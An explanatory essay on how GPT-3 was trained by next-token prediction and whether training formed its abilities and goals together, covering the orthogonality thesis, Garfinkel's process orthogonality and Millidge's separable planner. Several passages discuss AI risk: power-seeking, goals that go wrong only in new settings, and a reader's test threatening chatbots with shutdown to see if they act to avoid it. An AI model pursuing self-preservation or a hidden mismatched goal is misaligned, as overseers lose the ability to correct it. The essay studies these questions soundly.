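# What goal does GPT-3 have? Next-token prediction and the separation of capability from goals

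## How GPT-3 was trained, and what is meant by its objective

GPT-3 is a language model, a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which a language model reads and writes text. The AI company OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, having trained it only on next-token prediction. It could translate, do short sums, answer trivia questions and write news items that readers struggled to tell from real ones, although OpenAI had not trained it specifically for any of these tasks.

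GPT-3 is a useful test of the common view that engineers settle what an AI system can do separately from what it is trying to bring about. A single training process produced GPT-3's abilities and also its goal, if it has anything that deserves to be called one. One popular description is that GPT-3 tries to produce text that could plausibly be found on the internet. Other people locate its goals elsewhere, or deny that it has any. Much of the disagreement depends on how the training worked, and the mechanics are fairly simple.

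### The model and its data

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes GPT-3, a network with 175 billion parameters. Parameters, also called weights, are the adjustable numbers that determine how the network turns input into output. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, or about 210 billion words, since a token averages about 0.7 of a word. The network can take in at most 2,048 tokens at once, roughly 1,400 words, so anything earlier in a document has no effect on its predictions.

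The text came from five sources:

| Source | Share of the training mix | Passes through the source | Tokens available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common Crawl, after filtering | 60% | 0.44 | 410 billion |
| WebText2 | 22% | 2.9 | 19 billion |
| Books2 | 8% | 0.43 | 55 billion |
| Books1 | 8% | 1.9 | 12 billion |
| English Wikipedia | 3% | 3.4 | 3 billion |

Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages, WebText2 is a collection that OpenAI built by following links, and the two Books sets hold books from the internet. (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

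"Text from the internet" is only a rough description of GPT-3's training data, which was filtered and reweighted and included many books. OpenAI cut Common Crawl from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes by selecting for text that resembled high-quality reference texts. It then oversampled the sources it considered better. Wikipedia, for example, makes up about 0.6% of the available tokens but 3% of what the model trained on.

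GPT-3 is no longer available. OpenAI announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* (2023) that it would retire the four GPT-3 base models it offered, ada, babbage, curie and davinci, the last of which most people take to be the 175-billion-parameter model. It shut them down on 4 January 2024, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, and replaced them with babbage-002 and davinci-002. Like the originals, these were not trained to follow instructions, according to OpenAI's *davinci-002*. OpenAI scheduled their shutdown for 28 September 2026 and has since dropped both from its list of models awaiting retirement, so they are presumably gone too. Direct evidence about GPT-3 is therefore limited to what people recorded while it ran. OpenAI never released the weights, so outside researchers who want to look inside a network have had to use other models.

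### One training step

At each position in a passage of real text from the training set, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary of about 50,000, using only the tokens up to that point. Suppose the passage includes the words "the kettle began to whistle". After "the kettle began to", the network might give "boil" a probability of 0.5 and "whistle" 0.2, with the remaining 0.3 spread over all the other tokens. Because the next word in the passage is "whistle", the training program calculates the loss as the negative natural logarithm of 0.2, which is 1.61. If the network had given "whistle" a probability of 0.9, the loss would have been 0.11.

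The program then calculates, for each of the 175 billion weights, whether a slight increase or decrease would have lowered the loss, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. Each adjustment is based on predictions across a batch of many passages, totaling 3.2 million tokens, so training on 300 billion tokens took roughly 94,000 adjustments. GPT-3's training consisted of repeating this step. No person rated its output, and no program checked whether the output was true or useful.

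The network favoured "boil", but its next prediction still starts from the passage's actual words, "the kettle began to whistle". Throughout training, the model continues real text, never its own output. Machine-learning researchers call this teacher forcing. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) insist on distinguishing it from what happens when a model generates text, because people who argue about language models often confuse the two. In training, a bad prediction raises the loss at its position, but no prediction changes the text that follows.

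### Why the best prediction matches the frequencies

For a text of N tokens, the cross-entropy loss is the average of these individual losses:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the actual token at position i, and p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the network gave it, given the tokens before it. The loss is measured in nats if the logarithms are natural, and a lower loss is better. Bachmann and Nagarajan write the same objective with the sign reversed, as a sum of log-probabilities that training increases.

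The logarithm decides what sort of predictor this produces. Suppose that in the training text a certain context is followed by token A 70% of the time and by token B the other 30%. A model that gives A the probability q, and B the rest, has an average loss of −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). Some values:

| Probability given to A | Loss when A comes | Loss when B comes | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
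| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.611 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 4.605 | 1.389 |

Suppose the next token is A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. Compared with giving A a probability of 0.7, giving it 0.99 lowers the loss by about a third of a nat when A comes next but raises it by 3.4 nats when B does, so the average loss is higher. If q is the probability given to A, the slope of the average loss is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.7. The best policy is therefore to match the frequencies. Someone who had to name a single token should name A every time and would be right 70% of the time, but GPT-3's loss scores the probabilities it assigns.

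The minimum loss in this example is 0.611, not zero, because the text is unpredictable at that point, and no amount of training can change that. The lowest-loss prediction is the same whether or not A is true. If A is the right answer to a quiz question and B is a common mistake, that prediction still gives B a probability of 0.3.

### Writing as repeated sampling

A trained network outputs only probabilities for the next token. To generate text, a separate program picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context, runs the network again on the longer context, and repeats the process. The weights stay fixed throughout. The model continues its own output only at this stage, not during training.

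Text produced in this way tends to resemble the training text because of the chain rule of probability. Under this rule, the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. If A follows the context 70% of the time, and C then follows A half of the time, "A C" follows the context 35% of the time. A model with exactly the right next-token probabilities, sampled one token at a time, will therefore produce each passage as often as the source of the data does. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that this holds for any distribution over sequences, including the written solutions to hard problems.

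GPT-3's probabilities were not exactly right, and small errors can add up. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's illustration, a model with a 1% chance of error at each token has a more than 86% chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3's longer samples sometimes repeated themselves, lost coherence or contradicted themselves, but its short samples closely resembled human writing. They showed about 80 US participants 25 news headlines, each followed by either the human article or a GPT-3 article of about 200 words. Participants identified the source correctly 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. When the articles came from a deliberately bad model, participants were correct 86% of the time.

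In the same experiment, when the researchers gave GPT-3 only a proposed first sentence of a news story, it often treated the sentence as a tweet and produced replies. News made up a smaller share of its training text than of some earlier models', and a lone sentence like that on the internet may well be a tweet. Putting three earlier news articles in the context fixed this. Training had pushed the model toward likely continuations of whatever document the context seemed to come from, so the user's intention affected the output only as far as the context revealed it.

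The person who runs the model also chooses the sampling procedure. A program that always takes the most probable token would write A every time in the example above, and the output would no longer match the frequencies. For free-form test answers, Brown and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations going and selects the one with the best overall score. For multiple-choice tests, which produced some of the best-known measurements of GPT-3's abilities, they compared the probabilities it gave to the possible answers, without having it write anything.

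### What it takes to predict text well

The usual explanation for how next-token prediction can teach a network something like arithmetic is that some text is hard to predict without the ability that produced it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses the example of the question "What is 347 × 28?" followed by the start of a worked solution. A network that has learned only what such solutions look like can predict that digits will follow. One that has also learned the rule for last digits can predict that the product ends in 6. To put high probability on every digit of 9,716, a network needs something equivalent to long multiplication. Each partial improvement lowers the loss a little.

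In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay on GPT-3, Gwern Branwen argues that with enough examples, training ought to favour learning arithmetic over memorising answers. When there are only a few sums, a lookup table takes less of the network's capacity to store than a procedure for addition, so training favours memorisation at first. But the training text contains far more sums than any table could hold, and as examples accumulate, the simplest way to predict them all is to do the arithmetic. This argument is theoretical and would be weak without measurements to support it.

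Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on arithmetic. With a few example sums in the context, it got 100% of two-digit additions right, 80.2% of three-digit additions and 29.2% of two-digit multiplications. The researchers searched the training data for the 2,000 three-digit additions in their test and found 17 of them. When GPT-3 went wrong, it often failed to carry a 1, which is an error of calculation rather than recall. Next-token prediction rewards the ability to do arithmetic but doesn't guarantee that a model will learn it, as the low multiplication score shows. OpenAI also trained seven smaller models with the same objective and the same number of tokens. The largest of these, with 13 billion parameters, could do two-digit addition and subtraction only about half the time, so what a model can do depends on much besides its objective.

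Predicting stories requires a different sort of knowledge, about what characters want and know. Marks and colleagues print a passage completed by a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, before Anthropic trained it to be an assistant. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a vice-president's job, not knowing that he has been pursuing the same job for months. David gives her a lukewarm reference. Many words could grammatically come before "reference", and "glowing" is surely more common there than "lukewarm" in general. To give "lukewarm" a higher probability, the network has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. A system that predicts stories well has therefore learned a good deal about how people pursue goals, which is one reason it is so hard to tell whose goals its writing reflects.

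### Three things called "objective"

People who say that GPT-3's objective is to predict the next token may mean any of three things.

People who say that GPT-3's goal is to predict the next token may mean its training objective, the quantity that training adjusts the weights to improve. For GPT-3, this is the accuracy of its next-token probabilities, measured by cross-entropy loss. In this sense, the statement is true and undisputed. But the loss is part of the training program, not the network. When GPT-3 wrote a poem for a user, there was no real next token to compare its predictions with, so no loss was calculated.

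If "GPT-3's goal is to predict the next token" refers to its designers' purpose, the statement is false. OpenAI wanted a model that could take on a new language task from an instruction or a few examples, without a new dataset of thousands of examples for each task. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that their training objective weights every token equally and "lacks a notion of what is most important to ...", so a wrong comma counts as much as a wrong dose of medicine. They suggested that useful systems such as virtual assistants might be better thought of as taking goal-directed actions, and that prediction alone would probably hit limits. Marks and colleagues say that developers in general do not ultimately want predictive models, but train them because accurate prediction requires many other abilities.

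Or they may mean a learned goal, which is one that the trained model itself has and which may differ from the training objective. From here on, "goal" means what a system is trying to bring about, though people disagree about what a system must be like to have one. A low loss is evidence that the network predicts well, but it doesn't show whether anything in the network amounts to trying to predict well, or to trying to do anything.

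A capability is something a system can do when its behaviour is directed at doing it. The condition matters because GPT-3's behaviour was often directed at something else. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, it scored 14.4% when the prompt contained only an instruction and 41.5% when the prompt included example questions with answers. The weights were the same both times, so whatever enabled the higher score was already present when GPT-3 was given only the instruction.

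Pre-training is the first phase of training and, for GPT-3, the only large one. In it, the model is trained to predict the next token in a very large body of text. A model that has had only pre-training is a base model. Post-training is any later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or agent, using examples, human ratings or reinforcement learning (training by reward). The original GPT-3, from 2020, was a base model. OpenAI later sold related post-trained models under similar names, such as text-davinci-003, so remarks about "GPT-3" based on those models may not hold for the original.

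OpenAI trained GPT-3 by adjusting its 175 billion weights about 94,000 times to improve the probabilities it assigned to the next token in a filtered collection of web pages and books. After training, it could add, translate and write short news articles that readers could barely tell from human ones. Did training also give it a goal, and if so, which one? If the same process formed both the goal and the abilities, could either have been different without the other? This last question bears on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with any final goal.

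## The case that training builds capability and goal together

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the orthogonality thesis in a 2012 paper on the motivations of superintelligent machines. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong quotes Bostrom's claim that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake. Intelligence here means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. The standard example is a highly intelligent machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips.

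Bostrom argued against the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and then do it. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay critical of how people use the orthogonality thesis, goes through his reasons. One comes from David Hume, who thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could know everything about morality and have no desire to act on it. Another is that group loyalty and resentment of free-riders are products of human evolution, so an artificial mind need not have either.

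The orthogonality thesis became a premise in the classic argument that AI is dangerous, which runs roughly as follows. AI systems keep getting more capable, whatever anyone does about their goals. Working out how to give them good goals is a separate project, which may not be finished in time. By the thesis, a capable system won't correct a bad goal on its own. If the first extremely capable system has a bad goal, the result could be a catastrophe. The work on goals therefore needs to be finished before capability advances that far.

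Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, accepts the orthogonality thesis but rejects much of what people build on it. He made his case in a long interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), and in later answers to readers. The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goal are possible. The deadline picture also depends on an assumption about how people make AI systems, which Garfinkel calls process orthogonality. This is the assumption that giving a system capabilities and giving it goals are independent processes.

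Language and religion show that two traits can be independent in principle and still be acquired together. Someone could speak almost any language and hold almost any religion, yet most children get both from the same household. Knowing that every combination is possible does little to explain how a child ends up with a particular one.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* similarly objects that people slide from "an unfriendly AI is possible" to "it is likely" and then to "intelligence and goals are unrelated". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a similar objection to the companion thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals would seek similar means, such as power. He argues that the case for existential risk depends on a strong version of this thesis and that none of the leading defences establishes that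 version.

### Goals as useful descriptions

Garfinkel deliberately defines "goal" loosely. A system has the goal of doing X if it is sometimes useful to think of it as trying to do X. For example, it is useful to think of people as trying to avoid pain, and of a chess program as trying to win. He doesn't expect a more formal definition to help much, and he doubts there is a definite answer to what all of his cat's goals are.

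Every such system comes about through a series of changes, such as programmers editing code, a learning algorithm updating a network, or genes mutating. If process orthogonality were true, we could sort these changes fairly cleanly into ones that affect capabilities and ones that affect goals. Garfinkel thinks changes very commonly affect both. He gives four examples: the thermostat, the chess computer Deep Blue, OpenAI Five (a system that learned the video game Dota 2 by reinforcement learning) and the human brain.

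The brain and OpenAI Five are better examples of capability and goal being built together than the thermostat or Deep Blue. Evolution shaped our ancestors' intelligence and desires together, not in separate stages with separate sets of mutations. Likewise, no stage of OpenAI Five's training produced skilled play without a tendency to try to win. A thermostat has a dial that changes the target temperature without changing the mechanism, although no setting makes it control anything but temperature. Deep Blue falls somewhere in between, because the function its programmers gave it for scoring chess positions both directed it toward winning and provided a large part of its skill.

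One reader objected that much of the progress behind Deep Blue was in general computing, which would serve any goal, and that humans differ greatly in their values without differing in ability. Garfinkel agreed that better hardware helps all sorts of systems. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if someone could put a minus sign somewhere in Deep Blue's code and get a program that tries to lose. It would probably be worse at losing than the original was at winning, but it might still be pretty capable. His claim is therefore one of degree, and it is compatible with the goal being quite easy to separate from the skill in some systems.

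Goal and capability seem to take shape together partly because of his definition. If both are summaries of behaviour, almost any change in behaviour is liable to change both. The minus sign is a better test because its result doesn't depend on the definition. It tests whether a small change can reverse what the system is trying to do and leave most of its skill intact, as is probably possible for Deep Blue.

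### GPT-3 as an example, for and against

The interview came out in July 2020, but Garfinkel had recorded it about a year earlier, before OpenAI announced GPT-3. In the discussion that followed, a reader cited the model against his argument.

The reader thought GPT-3 looked more like a case where giving a system a goal is a separate project from making it capable. Others in 2020 reasoned similarly. The clear recipe for making GPT-3 more capable was to use a bigger network and more data. But GPT-3 might be able to do a task and still not do it. Getting it to apply its abilities to what a user wanted was another job, which people attempted by writing prompts, and nobody had a recipe for it.

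Garfinkel replied that, to whatever extent GPT-3 has a goal, the goal is to produce text that would be unsurprising to find on the internet. Training, he said, both gave it this goal and made it good at achieving it. He added that a version that wrote better-than-human novels would need a change in both what it can do and what it is trying to do, and he saw no clean distinction between the two. He endorsed GPT-3 as an example only in reply to someone else.

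His description is easier to assess against the steps of training:

1. Before training, the weights are random. The network can't do anything, and there is no use in thinking of it as trying to do anything.
2. Suppose a training passage comes from an arithmetic textbook and contains "36 + 47 = 83". The update raises the probability of the correct sum. It makes the network slightly better at adding, and slightly more inclined to write correct sums in text that resembles a textbook.
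3. Suppose another passage is a child's worksheet that contains "36 + 47 = 73", with the carried 1 forgotten. This update makes the network better at anticipating that mistake, and more inclined to write it in text that resembles a worksheet.
4. After some 94,000 updates, the network can add, and it adds where the document seems to call for it.

Training shapes both GPT-3's capabilities and its goal by using one loss to adjust one set of weights. OpenAI never had a version of GPT-3 that could add but did not yet have a goal.

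People wrote GPT-3's loss function as a separate part of the training program, so OpenAI could have replaced it and kept the hardware, the network design and the method of adjusting the weights. This is one objection to the view that training builds capability and goal together, and it resembles Garfinkel's concession about hardware. But these are only tools for making networks, and a network trained with the new loss would start from random weights and have to acquire its abilities from scratch.

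One could also doubt that the trained network is as undivided as the training procedure. Next-token prediction allows some weights to specialise in knowledge and others in controlling how that knowledge is used. OpenAI didn't build separate components for the goal and the skill, but GPT-3 may have developed them anyway. The evidence on whether it did comes mostly from attempts to change models after training.

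### A planner with replaceable parts

Process orthogonality is plainly true of some designs. Millidge, in *Orthogonality is expensive*, describes a planner with three parts: a world model that predicts the consequences of each action, a reward function that scores those consequences, and a search procedure that looks for the action with the best predicted score. In symbols, the planner chooses

a* = argmaxₐ E[R(s′)], where s′ ~ M(s, a)

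Here s is the present situation, a is a possible action, M is the world model, s′ is the situation M predicts and R is the reward function. A cleaning robot of this kind might have a reward function that counts the dust it removes. Replacing R with −R would produce a robot that skillfully spreads dust around the house, because M would still contain everything the robot had learned about where dust settles. A company could therefore spend years building the world model and choose the reward function at the very end.

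The corresponding expression for GPT-3 is p(next token | context; θ), where θ stands for all 175 billion weights. It has no R to replace. Putting the minus sign on the output instead would make the least probable tokens the most probable, and the model would produce gibberish. Avoiding plausible text takes hardly any skill, because nearly all of the 50,000 tokens are implausible at any given point, and a program that picked tokens at random would avoid it about as well.

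The minus sign works much better on a multiple-choice test, where a separate program picks the answer GPT-3 gave the highest probability. Suppose each question has two answers and this program picks the right one 70% of the time. If it picked the less probable answer instead, it would be wrong 70% of the time, and GPT-3's knowledge would be unchanged. Here the part that determines the whole system's goal is outside the network, and anyone can replace it.

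Armstrong defends the orthogonality thesis with a more ambitious version of this idea. He imagines an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. Someone could connect it to a weaker AI with any goal. The weaker AI would ask the oracle what would happen after each possible action, then choose the action that best served its goal. The combined system would be superintelligent and have the weaker AI's goal. GPT-3 would make a bad oracle because it predicts what documents contain, including common mistakes. But the construction shows that even if training ties a predictor's abilities to one task, the predictor can still serve another goal as part of a larger system.

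Millidge argues that engineers don't always build separable parts because planning afresh at every step takes a great deal of computation. Instead, they often train a system to go straight from situation to action. This takes less computation, but the habits the system learns for one reward function may be very bad for another. Some systems, such as the original deep Q-learning agents, learn everything from the reward, so they pick up only what matters for that reward and can't later recover what they ignored. Complete separation means storing information for goals that the system may never have. Millidge therefore expects most real systems to be partly separable, to a degree that depends on their makers' resources.

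GPT-3 is hard to place on this scale. OpenAI trained it end to end on one objective, like the Q-learning agents, but very little is irrelevant to that objective. Knowing about chess openings, recipes or contract law lowers the loss somewhere in its 300 billion training tokens. That would explain how a network with no replaceable goal can do so many tasks. A commenter on Millidge's essay suggests that models of this type have a limited sort of orthogonality, in that they are good at pursuing any goal that is plausible given their training data, which covers most goals a human might have.

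### Three claims under one name

People use "orthogonality" for at least three claims, and different evidence would count against each.

| Claim | What it amounts to | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possibility | An agent with almost any pairing of intelligence and final goal could exist | A proof that many such pairings cannot exist |
| Process orthogonality | Giving a system capabilities and giving it goals are independent processes | Systems in which the same changes produce both |
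| Runtime switching | A finished system can take on a new goal while running and keep its abilities | Systems that lose their abilities when the goal changes |

Millidge argues only about runtime switching. He originally distinguished this from the possibility claim in a footnote. After a reader found the essay confusing because of this, he agreed to move the distinction into the main text and considered calling his own subject "well factoredness".

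GPT-3 has no real bearing on the possibility claim. It is one system with one combination of abilities and goal (if it has a goal), and we can't conclude from one combination that the others are impossible.

GPT-3 does count against process orthogonality, at least for pre-training. If the claim is that building capability and setting goals are always independent processes, one counterexample is enough to refute it. If the claim is a forecast about how people will build powerful AI, GPT-3 matters only to the extent that its training is typical. Developers now add extensive post-training to a model that began the way GPT-3 did, and that later stage looks much more like a separate project of setting goals.

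Whether GPT-3 can switch goals at runtime depends on the level at which one describes its goal. Brown and colleagues wrote that pre-training gives a model "a broad set of skills and pattern recognition abilities", which it then uses to recognise the task it has been given. A prompt can make GPT-3 translate or do arithmetic without changing its weights. If translating counts as a goal, GPT-3 switches goals easily. But if its goal is to produce plausible text, it has the same goal throughout, and the prompt only changes which text is plausible.

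Both descriptions are legitimate under Garfinkel's definition, because both are sometimes useful. This partly explains why he disagreed with the reader who raised GPT-3. Garfinkel was talking about a general aim that training formed along with the skills, while the reader was talking about particular tasks that users have to get the model to do after training. I think GPT-3 is therefore a weaker example for either side than it first appears.

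### Replies to Garfinkel

Defenders of the thesis can answer that it was only ever a claim about possibility. Armstrong explicitly doesn't try to show that intelligence and goals can vary freely "in any dynamical sense", and he excludes goals that are cripplingly complex or that refer to the agent's own intelligence. *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, claims only that at least one suitable agent can exist, not that the thesis holds for every design or every way of constructing agents. A stronger form adds that the existence of such an agent involves no difficulty beyond that of achieving its goal. But this is still a claim about the agent, and it leaves open whether any given training method would produce it.

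This defence of the thesis succeeds, and Garfinkel doesn't dispute it, but it gives much less support to the deadline picture. Arbital uses the thesis to support two modest conclusions: that people could build a nice AI, and that if they try and fail, the AI won't decide to be nice anyway. Armstrong thinks the thesis is mainly a warning to people who design AI that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. None of these points indicates how likely failure is.

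Armstrong's paper even contains some support for Garfinkel. He writes that the thesis is trivially true of an agent with a separate utility function (a formula that scores outcomes, like R above), since its designers could substitute any other. He treats neural networks as a harder case. One of his methods for giving such an agent new goals is to add noise by flipping a few bits or introducing bugs. He expects this to make the agent somewhat less intelligent, and using evolution to restore its intelligence to undo some of the change in its goals. If independent processes produced intelligence and goals, restoring one wouldn't alter the other in this way.

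Garfinkel may be attacking a looser version of process orthogonality than the best-known authors defended. *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments* objects that several of the arguments he criticises do not appear in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* or in the AI Foom debate, an earlier exchange about how suddenly AI might advance. The looser version was certainly in circulation, though. Millidge opens his essay by calling it a common assumption that goals and intelligence can be cleanly separated.

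A different reply is that the final goal can stay fixed while skill grows. One of Garfinkel's readers gave the example of a chess program. As the program improves, it may acquire new instrumental goals, such as controlling the centre of the board, which it pursues only as a means to winning. Its final goal of winning never changes, so that goal doesn't develop along with the skill. Garfinkel answered that the line between final and instrumental goals is fuzzy, but this is a weak answer for chess, where the rules define winning exactly.

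The reply is harder to defend for GPT-3. The loss function stayed fixed throughout training, but it is part of the training program, not the network. It isn't useful to think of a network with random weights as trying to write plausible text, so on Garfinkel's definition, GPT-3 acquired that goal only as it acquired the skill.

Comparing finished models supports the reply better. "Tries to produce plausible text" fits OpenAI's 13-billion-parameter model about as well as it fits GPT-3, though only GPT-3 could reliably add two-digit numbers. Capability increased a great deal while the goal, described this way, stayed the same. That is the half of process orthogonality that the deadline picture uses. The comparison gives no evidence for the other half, that someone could have changed the goal and kept the capability.

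I think the strongest reply is that a goal can form together with a capability and still be the wrong goal. For example, OpenAI wanted GPT-3 to perform tasks from an instruction, but it often treated the opening sentence of a news story as a tweet.

In *AMA or discuss my 80k podcast episode*, Garfinkel argues that when goals and capabilities develop together, developers have a better chance of noticing a bad goal while the system is still weak. His example is a house-cleaning robot rewarded only for minimising dust. Its trainers would see the mistake long before the simulated robot learned to take over the world, and probably before it could turn a door knob. He adds that in many areas any hand-written reward function would be obviously inadequate, so developers would have to find better ways of conveying what they want before they had anything worth deploying. He thinks people could cause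 human extinction by accident only if training methods that looked promising produced systems that kill everyone, and nobody noticed the problem until such a system existed. He is sceptical of both conditions.

OpenAI did notice the shortcomings of GPT-3's training objective, and discussed them in the paper that introduced the model. But GPT-3's habits were visible in ordinary use. A goal that matched the intended one throughout training and differed only in new circumstances would be much harder to spot. In some experiments, a system's skill has carried over to a new setting but its goal hasn't.

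The reader who brought up GPT-3 also thought Garfinkel's point might be bad news. If the same process produces both capability and goal, developers may know exactly which goal they want but be unable to give it to the model, because the only process that produces the capability also produces a different goal. Something like this happened with GPT-3, on a small and harmless scale. OpenAI had hundreds of billions of tokens of ordinary text to train on, but no comparable set of examples of instructions carried out well.

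Garfinkel answered that no sane person has an incentive to deploy a system that is obviously pursuing a disastrous goal. The exceptions he considered were states that build one as a doomsday deterrent and groups that want to destroy humanity, and he thought both unlikely. His answer doesn't cover a product that people will pay for even though its goal is slightly wrong. GPT-3, which OpenAI sold access to for years, was such a product.

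## The view that GPT-3's goal is to produce plausible text

This view is attractive mainly because one short description covers much of GPT-3's behavior. GPT-3 wrote French after a few examples of translation, replied to the opening sentence of a news story as if it were a tweet, and did easy sums correctly after a few correct examples. Lin, Hilton and Evans reported in *TruthfulQA* (2021) that when GPT-3 was asked what rules all artificial intelligences currently follow, it named the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from science fiction.

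Other descriptions of GPT-3's goal fit only some of these cases. A system trying to help its user would have continued the news story. A system trying to tell the truth would not have cited the Three Laws, and one trying to deceive people would have had little reason to get the sums right. The description "tries to write what would plausibly come next" fits all four cases, and it lets us make a reasonable guess about what GPT-3 would do with a prompt nobody has tried.

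The essay *No, really, it predicts next tokens* takes the view about as far as it can go. Training adjusted every part of the network to improve next-token prediction. If some part of the network had another aim, it could only pursue that aim by making the output differ from the best prediction, and training pushes against any such difference. The essay imagines a model that knows its owner will shut it off forever unless its next word is "no", while the text so far calls for a line from a Rick Astley song. According to the essay, the model will write the lyric and be shut off. (The essay does allow that the characters a model writes can have goals, which is a view in its own right.)

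One reader tried this on ChatGPT and GPT-4, telling the model to answer everything with Astley's lyrics and then threatening to shut it down unless it wrote "no". It wrote "no" about two thirds of the time. Other readers thought this was compatible with the essay, because the threat could pass for a new instruction that cancelled the old one, or the exchange for a comedy routine in which someone refuses and then immediately gives in. The test also wasn't clean, since both models had been through post-training. But it exposes a weakness in the view, because if the lyric and "no" are both plausible, the description fits either result unless someone settles beforehand what counts as plausible.

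### Which text counts as plausible

AI safety researchers arguing online about GPT-3's training objective came up with four versions of it, which differ in what they imply for text from outside the dataset. Suppose someone gives GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on older text, the opening of a news article from March 2023: "OpenAI on Tuesday released its latest language model, GPT-".

| Version of the objective | What it calls for after this prompt |
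| --- | --- |
| Predict the next word | "4", because that is how the article continues |
| Predict the next word, supposing the text is typical 2019 internet text | Probably "2", OpenAI's latest model in 2019 |
| Predict the next word, supposing the text is a random sample from the training dataset, with OpenAI's weights for each source | Nothing definite, because the dataset doesn't contain this text |
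| The same, but counting only the text GPT-3 actually saw in training | Nothing definite, for the same reason |

The last two versions differ on text that OpenAI collected but never used to train GPT-3, such as more than half of the filtered Common Crawl text. For a passage in that text, there is a right answer under the third version but not under the fourth.

All four versions call for much the same predictions on the passages GPT-3 trained on, so training did not clearly favor any one of them. GPT-3's predictions on the 2023 article depend on how the patterns it learned extend to new text, and nobody chose that when they wrote the loss function.

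The person who listed the versions wanted to know whether GPT-3 could perform badly on its own training objective in unfamiliar circumstances. The third version is the closest to what OpenAI did, but it makes the question meaningless because it sets no standard for prompts outside the dataset. One respondent accepted this, saying that there is a fact about the training signal GPT-3 received on the text it trained on, and that for other text there is only the signal it would have received. The respondent also saw no real difference between the third and fourth versions, because "the GPT-3 training data" ordinarily means the data the model saw.

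Another reply recommended dropping the question and asking for a "training story", an account of what sort of model the developers hope to get and why they expect the training to produce it. GPT-3's developers hoped for a model that picks up a task from a few examples, and they expected to get one because predicting such varied text takes a broad set of skills. This approach has the advantage of matching what developers care about, since hardly anyone who was optimistic about language models hoped for a system that pursues low cross-entropy for its own sake.

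The questioner worried that training stories would make it easier for developers to convince themselves that a model does what they meant. A third participant answered that developers can already do this, and that a story at least lets sceptics see the reasoning. The questioner also thought the ambiguity was useful, because anyone who assumes that a model ends up with the goal it was trained on should have to pick one version of that goal and explain why training would have led to it.

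People who describe GPT-3 as trying to produce plausible internet text seem to mean something like the second version. That version gives an answer for every prompt, and it explains the tweets. But they arrived at it by watching what GPT-3 writes, and the training run didn't single it out.

### Predicting text is harder than writing it

Producing plausible text is also different from predicting text well. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) illustrates the difference with prime numbers. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, and one line reads "8,633, 89, 97". Whoever wrote the page picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them. A model reads 8,633 first, and to give 89 a high probability it has to find the factors. Someone doing this on paper would try 23 smaller primes before getting to 89. A computer can instantly multiply two primes that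 are hundreds of digits long, but no publicly known method can factor the product in practice.

A page of made-up numbers would look as plausible as the real one to a reader who didn't check, but it would be a very poor prediction of the real page.

Yudkowsky, who is best known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, was answering a common argument. It holds that a model trained to imitate human text can't become more intelligent than the humans who wrote it. He gives several more cases in which the predictor needs more skill than the writer:

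- Some web pages list hashes, each followed by the text it came from. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and cryptographers design hash functions so that nobody can work back from the code. Writing such a page is easy, and predicting it means breaking the function.
- The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment. The authors only had to look, but a predictor has to work it out from the description of the method.
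- People spend hours or days on a piece of writing. The model has to predict each word of it in a fixed and fairly small number of computing steps.
- People make mistakes without meaning to. To predict which mistake someone will make, a model has to know that person well, and an actress who could do this on stage would not be as error-prone as her character.

He concludes that the training task is harder than being a human and that it would be surprising if these models ended up thinking the way humans do.

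Yudkowsky doesn't claim that any existing model can factor large products, and GPT-3 couldn't even multiply reliably. Lin and colleagues report that it answered 14812 when asked for 1241 × 123. The right answer is 152,643. GPT-3's answer is a bad prediction of what a textbook would print, but it looks passable as the answer to a multiplication problem, so whether it counts as a failure depends on the goal we assign to GPT-3. If we say the goal is to produce plausible text, a lack of skill can count as success.

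The objections posted under Yudkowsky's essay are mostly about how much a hard training task reveals about the trained model. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agrees that GPT is best thought of as a predictor. But he points out that the loss function doesn't determine whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say, or by predicting it. He suggests comparing a prompt that asks for the outcome of a news story with one that asks for a human's step-by-step reasoning about the outcome. If the model does better with the second, some of its ability comes from copying the steps people take, which work for the model for the same reason they work for people. He expects each prompt to do better in some ways, and thinks copied reasoning is more useful for most economically valuable work.

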